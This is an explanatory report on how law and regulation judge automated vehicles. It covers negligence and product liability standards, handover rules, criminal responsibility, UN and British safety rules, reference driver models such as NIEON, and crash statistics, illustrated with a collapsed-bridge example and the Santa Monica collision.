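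*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) gives two further reasons. Courts could keep their rules on shared fault, so a pedestrian who stepped out carelessly would recover less in damages. The proposal would also preserve the American division of powers, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. If the law treats the automated driver as equipment, the states could lose much of their role.

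Others doubt that special rules are necessary. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* points out that dozens of states have allowed automated driving without changing their liability rules. Using an economic model, Talley (2019) finds in *Automatorts* that several familiar negligence rules can handle encounters between human and machine drivers. But the computer driver concept also keeps negligence law. The statute adds certainty about whose negligence counts, which otherwise depends on what each company concedes in court.

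### Handing over control

Many automated cars still have a person in the driver's seat. For these, *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes rules based on four modes of operation.

| Mode | What the person does | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Drives | The person |
| Supervisory | Watches the road, or stands by to take over | Depends on the handover rules |
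| Autonomous | Nothing | The manufacturer |
| Testing | Supervises an unfinished system as a trained test driver | The manufacturer |

In supervisory mode, the person can't be at fault for a set period after the car signals them to take over. Without this protection, a manufacturer could program its cars to hand over control in any unfamiliar situation, making that person liable for every hazard its designers hadn't specified.

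The length of the period is debatable. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), a commentary by Widen and Koopman, cites the ten seconds in a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. A car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in that time. Ten seconds may be generous for someone already watching the road, but *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* warns that people who have stopped paying attention can take tens of seconds to understand the situation again. A car may also hand over control too late for anyone to prevent a crash. Koopman therefore adds that the car must monitor the driver effectively, and that the person has to intervene only when they could reasonably be expected to know they should.

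### Should a machine get the allowance for emergencies?

The phrase "in similar circumstances" raises the question of whether the sudden emergency doctrine applies to machines. Under that doctrine, courts are lenient with people in emergencies, mainly because they have no time to think. A machine differs from a person in its speed, when its choices were made, and how much information it has about the world.

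A machine's faster reactions are a reason to treat it less leniently than a human driver. At 50 km/h, software that reacts in 0.3 seconds instead of a driver's 1.5 can start braking almost 17 metres earlier. Software also doesn't panic, so a court has no reason to give it the leniency due to a driver who steers the wrong way out of fright. But neither a human nor a machine can stop a car from 50 km/h in five metres, so the standard for machines must still allow for physical limits.

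The timing of the choice also counts against leniency, though less simply. Emmons (2020), in *The Reasonable Robot Standard*, points out that an automated car's responses are programmed beforehand, whereas a driver decides in the moment. This fits the Cruise car, whose engineers had decided in advance that it should pull over after a side impact. It is less accurate for a hazard that nobody considered, because no engineer chose how the car would respond. But the company had plenty of time to think before it chose to put the car on the road with that gap in its abilities.

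The human doctrine can deal with this because it doesn't protect people whose earlier negligence led to the emergency. For a driver, that negligence usually happened seconds or minutes before the crash, but for a manufacturer the relevant conduct can include years of development. For example, a year before the San Francisco blackout, a federal advisory committee warned that automated vehicles might fail at dark traffic signals when a power cut slowed their communications (Smith, 2026, *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*). Waymo would find it hard to argue that such an event was unforeseeable.

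A machine can also create its own emergency. Koopman and Widen describe an automated car that turned across the path of a speeding vehicle because it predicted that the other vehicle would turn too. When the other vehicle came straight on, the automated car made an emergency stop in its lane, and the two collided. A careful driver would have waited for the other vehicle to pass, so having too little time to avoid the crash is a poor excuse, even though the other driver was speeding.

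The best argument for leniency is that a machine lacks general knowledge, but manufacturers have a weaker claim to leniency than human drivers do. Koopman told the House subcommittee that the AI in these vehicles is good at what it has been taught and bad at surprises. A person who has never seen a road give way still knows what a hole is, while the AI may not. Yet *Nettleship* held a learner to the standard of a qualified driver, and a manufacturer deserves less sympathy than a learner. The lorry driver in *Mansfield* didn't know about his illness, whereas manufacturers know that their software lacks general knowledge and can compensate with lower speeds or a narrower operational design domain.

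### A car approaches a collapsed bridge

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 70 km/h at night towards a bridge that has just partly collapsed. Its designers never considered a missing road surface. The map still shows a bridge and the sensors find no object in the lane, so the software recognises the danger only 25 metres from the edge. It reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², but the car goes over the edge at 38 km/h.

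An attentive human who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 56 metres to stop from that speed, while a machine that recognises the danger at once needs 33. In one version of the case, the gap is visible from 60 metres away, and in the other, the span falls when the car is 40 metres from it.

| Standard the court applies | Gap visible from 60 m | Span falls 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive human | Negligent: a human would have stopped | Not negligent: a human would have gone over at 54 km/h |
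| A human's understanding with a machine's reactions | Negligent | Negligent: such a driver would have stopped |
| Allowance for anything outside the machine's training | Not negligent | Not negligent |

The last standard is the worst, because a company that tested less would have more excuses. Widen and Koopman propose the first as a minimum. It works well when the gap is visible from 60 metres, but when the span falls suddenly, it doesn't require the manufacturer to use a machine's main advantage.

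The middle standard would correct that, but it requires a combination of abilities that perhaps no driver has yet had. It could also make manufacturers liable for crashes that other people cause. Marchant and Bazzi warn in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that automated vehicles can avoid so many collisions that a lawyer could argue in almost any crash that the vehicle should have avoided it. A reasonable compromise is to apply the human minimum in negligence claims and consider the machine's extra abilities in product liability claims, where the court can examine whether a better design was available.

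### What product liability adds

In a typical American design-defect claim, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the bridge, the alternative might be software that slows the car unless it can confirm there is road ahead. The court's view of whether that software was worth adding can depend on how broadly the court describes the hazard.

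Suppose a check for missing road ahead costs a fleet $1 million a year in development and delays, and each crash it prevents would cost $20 million. If collapsed bridges alone would cause one crash a century, the check saves $200,000 a year, less than it costs. But the same check also detects sinkholes, washed-out roads and open trenches. If all of these hazards together would cause one crash a decade, it saves $2 million a year, and leaving it out looks like a defect. Describing the hazard broadly is fairer because engineers don't need to predict which kind of hole the car will encounter.

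A new European Union product liability directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires, and that this caused the damage, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

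The manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries may restrict this defence. It wouldn't help the manufacturer to show that none of its own staff had thought of the problem. Engineers have long known that bridges collapse, so the defence would probably fail in the bridge case, and in most cases where a hazard is "unspecified" only because one company left it out.

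*Regulating driving automation in the EU* describes two EU proposals on civil liability, one of which became the directive. The European Commission withdrew the other, on liability for AI, in 2025, so national law still decides most questions of negligence.

### The reasonable robot

The law professor Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that if a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, a court should apply negligence law to the machine's actions instead of holding the supplier strictly liable. Once machines are generally safer than people, he would make their performance the standard for judging both machines and human drivers.

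After the bridge collapse, a court using this benchmark would examine how comparable systems behave. If nine out of ten would have stopped, the court would find the tenth negligent. The standard would then rise as the technology improved, unlike the human standard. But if all ten would have driven over the edge, the court would find none of them negligent, even though any attentive person would have stopped. The Cato Institute similarly argues that, in negligence cases generally, courts that rely too much on industry custom can set the standard too low, because custom may lag behind the precautions worth taking.

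Machines are most likely to share a weakness when they face hazards their designers did not specify, because companies use similar sensors and often overlook similar things. Comparing machines with each other is therefore more useful for assessing reaction times and braking than for assessing how well they recognise strange dangers, which still requires the human standard as a minimum.

### Paying without finding fault

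Another approach is to compensate the injured person without deciding whether anyone drove badly. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries that arise from its operation, even if the keeper is not at fault. Liability is capped at €10 million per accident when an autonomous driving function is in use. The main exception is force majeure, which covers outside events that nobody could have foreseen or prevented even with the utmost care. A keeper who relied on this exception after the bridge collapse would have to address the fact that a machine could have stopped in 33 metres, so what the car should have done would still matter.

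Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, introduce the act through the problems that such vehicles create for negligence law. The victim doesn't have to prove what the software should have recognised, but still has to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, and an insurer might blame the bridge.

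Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argues for a similarly simple rule, that the company must pay for injuries whether or not it could have foreseen the danger. This gives the company a reason to look for dangers that nobody has listed, provided that finding them costs less than the injuries. The rule is probably the best one for compensation, but it doesn't establish whether the car drove acceptably, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to keep the fleet on the road.

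### Who answers in criminal law when nobody drove?

Koopman and Widen imagine a passenger asleep in a reclining seat that the manufacturer provided for sleeping. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the passenger. Prosecutors have already charged people who were supposed to watch the road while supervising automation. According to JURIST, the operator in Uber's Tempe crash pleaded guilty to a felony, and a Tesla owner pleaded no contest after a fatal crash while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The commentary warns that an American court could treat someone the same way even if the manufacturer had said they could watch a film.

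Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, explain why it is hard to find a better defendant. Criminal negligence generally requires that a person took a risk they foresaw or should have foreseen. But engineers may be unable to predict what a machine-learning system will do, the user can't control it, and many people contribute to its design. Knowing that the car might crash one day isn't enough to make someone negligent, because everyone knows that driving carries some risk. Giannini and Kwik call these situations "negligence failures" and compare how three countries have dealt with them.

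One option Singapore's law reformers discussed for AI systems in general would borrow from workplace safety law. Under that law, a company can be guilty of failing to take practicable precautions even if no single employee foresaw the harm.

Under a 2021 French ordinance on automated driving, the driver isn't criminally responsible for what the car does while the automated system is properly in control. The manufacturer can be guilty of involuntary homicide or injury, but only if a prosecutor proves that it was at fault.

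The British model gives the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives itself. It also creates offences for companies that withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Parliament passed a version of this model in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

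The difference would matter after the bridge collapse if engineers had reported that the software ignored missing road surfaces and managers had released it anyway. A French prosecutor could argue that releasing it was a criminal fault. The British offences would apply most clearly if the company had also hidden the report from the regulator. If nobody had thought about missing surfaces, a conviction would be unlikely in either country. That is reasonable, because prison and fines are poor remedies for failing to imagine a hazard, and the victim can still receive compensation.

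Giannini and Kwik also recommend that users be trained and licensed, and that researchers test takeover requests on real people. A rule that makes someone criminally responsible ten seconds after an alarm is fair only if most people can take control in that time.

The clearest criminal penalty against a robotaxi company so far resembles the British offences. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine in 2024 for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation of the San Francisco crash, not for how its car drove.

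### What the cases have decided

Recent lawsuits over driverless cars have produced little law on the standard of care, partly because companies settle. Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Cruise paid between $8 million and $12 million to settle with the woman its car dragged, so no court decided how carefully the car should have behaved after the first impact.

In a 2025 lawsuit, the cyclist Jenifer Hanki alleges that a passenger opened the door of a Waymo into a San Francisco bicycle lane while a second Waymo was moving into the lane. She says that she hit the door and was thrown into the second car. Her complaint accuses Waymo of negligence and strict product liability, and alleges that its system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists failed. No court has found Waymo liable for the collision. The case could show how the two theories differ, since the negligence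 claim concerns where the cars went and the product liability claim concerns how well the warning system worked.

In *Wilkins v. Cruise* in July 2026, a California appeal court sent an injured Cruise passenger's claim to private arbitration because he had accepted the app's terms. If other courts agree, public rulings on how a robotaxi should drive will come mainly from claims by pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars.

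In an older case, a company came closer to accepting the human standard. In 2017 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, collided with a Cruise test car that had begun to change lanes and then moved back. The car had a safety driver, and the police blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors, which settled in 2018. In Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen interprets the company's admissions in that case as accepting that its vehicles owe other road users a duty of care. But that concession doesn't bind other companies.

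American law remains unsettled. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reported in May 2026 that some courts had begun to impose strict liability, but that legislatures had adopted neither strict liability nor a "reasonable computer driver" standard.

The largest verdict comes from a driver-assistance case, in which a person was still responsible for driving. In 2019 a Tesla driver relying on Autopilot went through a stop sign in Florida and hit two people, killing one. A jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages, and a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over a fatal crash in 2023 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026) and one involving a fire truck, just before a jury could decide it (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*,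 2026). These cases are mostly about how a manufacturer and an inattentive driver share the blame, so they are weak guidance on how careful a car must be when nobody is supposed to be watching.

### Can a jury judge a machine?

One objection to any of these trials is that jurors can't read code. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* argues that asking judges and juries to assess the limits of engineering will be needlessly contentious and costly, and proposes replacing both negligence and product liability once highly automated vehicles are common. The objection is strong against design-defect trials but weaker against trials of the computer driver, because jurors can watch a video of a car approaching a hole without knowing how its software works.

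But they do need the video. Smith recounts that Tesla insisted for years that it didn't have key data about the 2019 crash, until an independent expert recovered the data from the car. Access to a vehicle's records may matter more to an injured person than the exact wording of the standard.

Jurors may also be biased. Marchant and Bazzi expect them to be especially harsh on exotic AI and to award punitive damages more often. They also worry that a stricter standard for machines could delay cars that are safer than human drivers. Their example is the Tempe crash, where they assume a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, which undermines the example, but the general concern is reasonable. Asking jurors what an attentive person would have done at least gives them a familiar comparison.

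A human standard could also stall progress, because a manufacturer has less reason to improve a car that already drives as well as a careful person. The machine's 1.2-second advantage in reaction time would then have no legal value. But Widen and Koopman's standard is a minimum, and a manufacturer that ignored a cheap improvement can still be liable under product liability law. Companies also save money whenever they prevent a crash for which their car would have been at fault. Progress is most likely to stall on crashes that a human couldn't have avoided, such as the one in which the bridge falls 40 metres ahead.

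The hardest objection to applying the human standard is that a whole fleet can make the same mistake at once. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update, a power cut or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds of cars together. Negligence law deals with one crash at a time, usually months or years later, so it can't stop the second car from repeating what the first one did. Regulators have to do that, by restricting the fleet or taking it off the road.

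But a shared mistake also limits the emergency allowance. When one robotaxi drives into the gap left by a collapsed bridge, the manufacturer learns about the problem for every car it runs, whereas one human driver's experience may not prepare the next. The manufacturer may need a few days to understand what happened and longer to correct the software, but it can keep its cars away from similar places in the meantime. If a second Waymo had driven into a similar flood a month after the one in San Antonio, with no new restrictions in place, Waymo could not reasonably have called it a sudden emergency.

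## How is a careful and competent driver turned into a test?

After a crash, a court can compare how the car drove with what a reasonable person would have done. A regulator has to make that comparison before the car goes on sale, for situations that have not happened yet. New UN rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the phrase "careful and competent". This standard is fairly easy to turn into a test for a specified danger, such as a car cutting in on a motorway, but much harder for one that nobody specified.

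### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that require type approval, such as those in the EU. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

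Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure is slower. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. If adopted, it would take effect at the end of January 2027.

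Global Technical Regulation 26 needed only the vote, but it doesn't change any country's law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start a national process to incorporate some or all of it, and give written notice if the party can't. China has described a national regulation that builds on the draft with more detail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Federal law requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but the UN text sets no numerical level of performance.

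The draft that Sidley quotes requires the ADS to detect and respond to relevant objects and events. Its driving "shall not cause a collision", and it must aim to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions. Uber's software in the Tempe crash would have failed that last requirement. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, adds that the ADS must respond appropriately in normal, critical and failure situations, and reduce the risks from its own limitations.

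In a British discussion paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the reasons for a car to bring itself to a stop, or "mitigated risk condition", include leaving the operational design domain (ODD), collisions, faults, a remote shutdown and a person's failure to take over. The paper leaves unresolved how to assess the risk of the stop and whether the car should switch off its automated driving afterwards. Four countries and a European safety council have proposed a related change that would require the car to perform the fallback itself, rather than simply begin handing over control, when there is too little time for a person to take over.

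The rules rely more on a safety case than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to support this argument with simulations, track tests and real driving. It also has to submit to audits of how it manages safety and report incidents after release.

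A fixed set of tests covers only the hazards its designers thought of. A safety case has an advantage for unspecified hazards because it can include an argument about how the car behaves when nothing in its specification fits. But the manufacturer writes the safety case and may also leave out a danger that its engineers overlooked.

### Two ways to apply the phrase

Manufacturers have to explain what they mean by a competent and careful driver. According to UNECE, the guidance proposed to accompany the rules gives them at least two ways to do this. They can use a reference driver model, which calculates how such a driver would have responded in a particular conflict, and compare the car's response with the result. Or they can list what careful drivers do, such as slowing down in fog, and check that the car does the same. The guidance doesn't favor either approach, and manufacturers can combine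 them. A finished version of the guidance went to the UN forum's November 2026 session.

The two approaches can give opposite results. A car that brakes very well but drives too fast past a school could do well when compared with a reference driver and badly when checked against a list of behaviours. If manufacturers can choose between the approaches, a regulator should be suspicious of a safety case that uses only one.

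### Britain's ten principles

The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), published on 17 June, contains ten draft principles for how automated vehicles should behave. The Secretary of State would have to consider them when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely on British roads.

Three of the principles apply directly to emergencies. A vehicle should stay under control "including during unexpected events or rapidly changing conditions". It should predict and detect hazards, then take "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm". It should also recognise its limits and have "appropriate strategies in place" for when it might exceed them. Other principles cover dealing safely with the emergency services and not disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. These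 aims are sensible, but an engineer still has to work out which action is "contextually appropriate" when, for example, the road ahead is missing.

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport rejected this mainly because Britain has no self-driving vehicles in widespread use, so there would be too little data to show whether a vehicle met the target. Crash rates also differ between types of road, some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and the results would arrive only after the vehicle was in use.

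The shortage of data is a strong reason. Suppose human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, and a British pilot scheme drives 2 million miles without one. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have no such crash about two times in three (e^−0.4 = 0.67), so the pilot's record would be very little evidence that its vehicles are safer.

The department also decided against a standard higher than "careful and competent" because nobody had defined one and it expected that going beyond the UN rules would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the human standard was not ambitious enough for machines. The department answers that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver.

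Britain's driving-test agency has worked with the country's vehicle approval agency to adapt driving examiners' framework for checking how autonomous vehicles behave. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding test that would compare the vehicle with a driver good enough to be admitted to examiner training.

A driving test works for people because an examiner can infer a lot from a small sample. Someone who drives well for 40 minutes almost certainly also knows not to drive into a river. The same inference is unsafe for a machine. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles, mostly well, when one entered the flood in San Antonio. So an examiner of machines has to test strange situations directly and keep some of them secret so that developers can't train for them.

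### A car cuts in at 70 km/h

UN Regulation 157, an older set of rules for automated lane keeping, contains two reference driver models. They help determine whether a careful human could prevent a collision when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If a careful human could prevent the collision, the automated car should too.

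The first model, as UNECE sets it out, divides the response into perceiving the danger, deciding to brake and braking. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when a car doing 70 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gap between them shrinks by 8.3 metres a second. Drivers normally wander a little within their lane, so timing starts only when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its original lane.

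| Stage of the response | Duration | How much the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving that the other car is cutting in | 0.4 s | 3.3 m |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s | 6.3 m |
| Braking builds up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 0.6 s | 4.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 s | 2.4 m |
| Total | 2.55 s | 16.5 m |

The model driver brakes only when a collision is less than two seconds away, as it is here by the end of the delay. If the gap is 20 metres when timing starts, the model driver avoids the other car, so the automated car should too. If the gap is 12 metres, the model driver hits the other car while still travelling 28 km/h faster than it, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

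A machine that started braking after 0.3 seconds instead of 1.15 would need a gap of only 9.5 metres. At gaps between 9.5 and 16.5 metres, it could prevent a crash that the human standard excuses. Regulation 157 acknowledges that automated cars may be able to prevent some "unpreventable" collisions, but its benchmark doesn't require them to. Liability law also excuses these crashes if it holds machines only to the human standard.

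The second model brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² as a conflict develops and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent. Both models can brake but not steer, and both react only to other vehicles. Neither indicates how soon a careful driver would notice a flooded road or a hole.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

A reference driver is useful only if it drives like the person it represents. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real US cases in which a driver had narrowly avoided a car cutting in. They reconstructed each case from video and radar, replaced the driver's braking with a constant speed, and let a model take over.

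The first model generally braked later than the real drivers did and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the drivers did, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that regulators need substantially better models.

The sample slightly favours the human drivers, because it excludes crashes and therefore anyone who reacted too late to avoid one. This probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events the search first produced were crashes. The sample also suits the models, because it leaves out distracted drivers and those who steered to safety.

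The first model's lateness is the more worrying result, because a manufacturer could show that its car matches the benchmark even though ordinary attentive drivers would have done better. A car built to match a benchmark that brakes too early might brake whenever a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, and surprise the driver behind.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo built its own reference driver, NIEON. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) explain in *Being good (at driving)* that the name stands for a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. The first model in Regulation 157 has fixed delays, but NIEON's response time depends on the situation. It runs from the moment the scene first contradicts what an attentive driver would expect, and it is longer if the evidence builds up slowly. NIEON therefore responds faster to a car that swerves abruptly than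 to one that drifts across.

In 2022, Waymo published a comparison of the model and its own software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The model and the software each took the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

| | Crashes avoided | Reduction in the risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON model | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

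The model has no superhuman abilities, so attention alone would have prevented most of these crashes. Waymo's software also prevented a third of the crashes that the model didn't, an advantage over a good human driver.

Waymo developed the software, the reference driver and the simulations, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. The result is also less informative about emergencies that the designers did not specify, because the crashes were ones that human drivers had got into. Such crashes can show whether a machine avoids human mistakes, but they include few of the mistakes that only a machine would make, such as dragging a pedestrian while pulling over.

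### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

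If that is right, the car's quick reaction made a large difference, because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the comparison assumes the car and the human driver were travelling at the same speed when the child appeared, so it measures only what happened afterwards. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day, the other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

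A rough calculation shows how much the earlier speed could matter. If the car reacted in 0.3 seconds, and both it and the modelled human driver would brake at 7 m/s², Waymo's figures imply that the child appeared about 5.9 metres ahead and that the modelled driver took 0.6 seconds to react. That driver would then have stopped about 0.6 metres short of the child from 12 mph, and Waymo's car would have stopped just in time from 16 mph.

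The exact speeds depend on the assumed braking, and 17 mph is already slow for most city traffic. Still, a careful driver who sees children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might well slow to 12 mph. The Waymo car could therefore have responded better than an attentive human would and still have driven less carefully. In *Graham v. Check*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court made a similar point about approaching a junction.

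A reference model could also include the approach, but its developers would need to know how fast careful drivers pass a school at drop-off time. The British draft principles indicate suitable data. They call for comparisons with unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding human drivers in similar places and circumstances.

### What 220 million miles can't show

Fleet statistics avoid the problem of choosing a starting speed because they count every crash, however it began. Waymo's cars have had 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles, the latest of several very good results. An earlier study, which the Department for Transport cites, covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

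Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Waymo supplied data for this study too, and it covers far fewer miles than the latest crash comparison.

These studies compare the cars with average drivers instead of careful ones. Critics often object to this, but comparing the cars with careful drivers probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Suppose careful drivers have half as many serious crashes as average drivers. Where average drivers would have 100, careful drivers would have 50 and Waymo's cars six, which is 88% fewer than the careful drivers.

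Rare emergencies are a more serious problem, because they hardly affect the average. Suppose human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 5 million miles, or 44 in 220 million miles. A fleet with 94% fewer would have between two and three. Now suppose that one mile in 100,000 involves a strange emergency, and that human drivers are 100 times as likely to crash seriously in such a mile. Human drivers would then have 0.044 serious crashes in the 2,200 emergency miles out of 220 million.

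If the fleet is ten times worse than human drivers in these emergencies, it has 0.44 serious crashes in them. Adding these to its other crashes lowers its advantage from 94% to 93%, a difference far too small to detect. The fleet could therefore have an excellent average whether it behaves very well or very poorly in emergencies. After a citywide disaster the proportions would be different, because the fleet might drive thousands of emergency miles in one afternoon.

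Regulators can get more information from the same mileage by counting near misses and other warning signs. A European Commission paper of October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of several such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. Of the two reported measures, following distance was better at distinguishing crashes from normal driving. It would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such measures can identify a car that follows too closely long before it hits anything, but they can't identify one that is about to drive into deep water.

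### Good driving when nobody gets hit

All these tests are based on collisions, yet the robotaxis that blocked junctions during the San Francisco blackout mostly didn't hit anyone. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, four of whom work at Waymo, propose a broader standard called "Drivership". They define good driving as behaviour that fits what road users can expect of each other, which includes both safety and "socially-aware" behaviour when nobody is in danger.

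They distinguish three kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs, based on experience, about what other road users will do. Normative expectations are beliefs about what road users ought to do. "Furtherance" expectations concern what they could do to keep improving the transport system. Drivership consists mainly of normative expectations, within the limits of what is physically and technically possible.

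At a dark traffic light, for example, drivers may expect from experience that some people will fail to take turns, while still believing that everyone should. They might also hope that a robotaxi company would tell the city where the failed light is. A car that copied typical behaviour would match what drivers expect but violate their belief about how people should drive, which is one reason recordings of ordinary driving are a poor definition of good driving.

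Fraade-Blanar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the first recorded death of a person hit by a car in the United States. In New York in 1899, Henry Bliss stepped off a streetcar and into the path of a car that was passing unusually close because of a parked truck. The driver was charged with manslaughter and acquitted. No traffic code existed yet, and the driver may have been unable to avoid Bliss at the last moment. But he could perhaps have anticipated passengers getting off and slowed before entering the gap. The Santa Monica investigation raised almost the same question 127 years later.

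The paper also cites a California rule that fits this approach. Manufacturers must certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law, except when departing from it is necessary to make the occupants or other road users safer. The rule reflects people's expectation that drivers will obey the law but use some judgement about when not to.

Drivership's main weakness is that it is hard to measure. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues complain that an ISO standard on ethical driving, with principles such as showing kindness to other road users, offers little practical guidance. Their own framework has the same problem until someone defines how to measure it. People may also have no settled expectations about how a driverless car should behave in an earthquake.

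However, some expectations are clear enough to test even in a strange emergency. Nearly everyone expects a driver to make way for a fire engine. A regulator could put a car at a dark junction on a test track, delay every reply from its remote staff, send a fire engine up behind it and time how long the car takes to clear the road.
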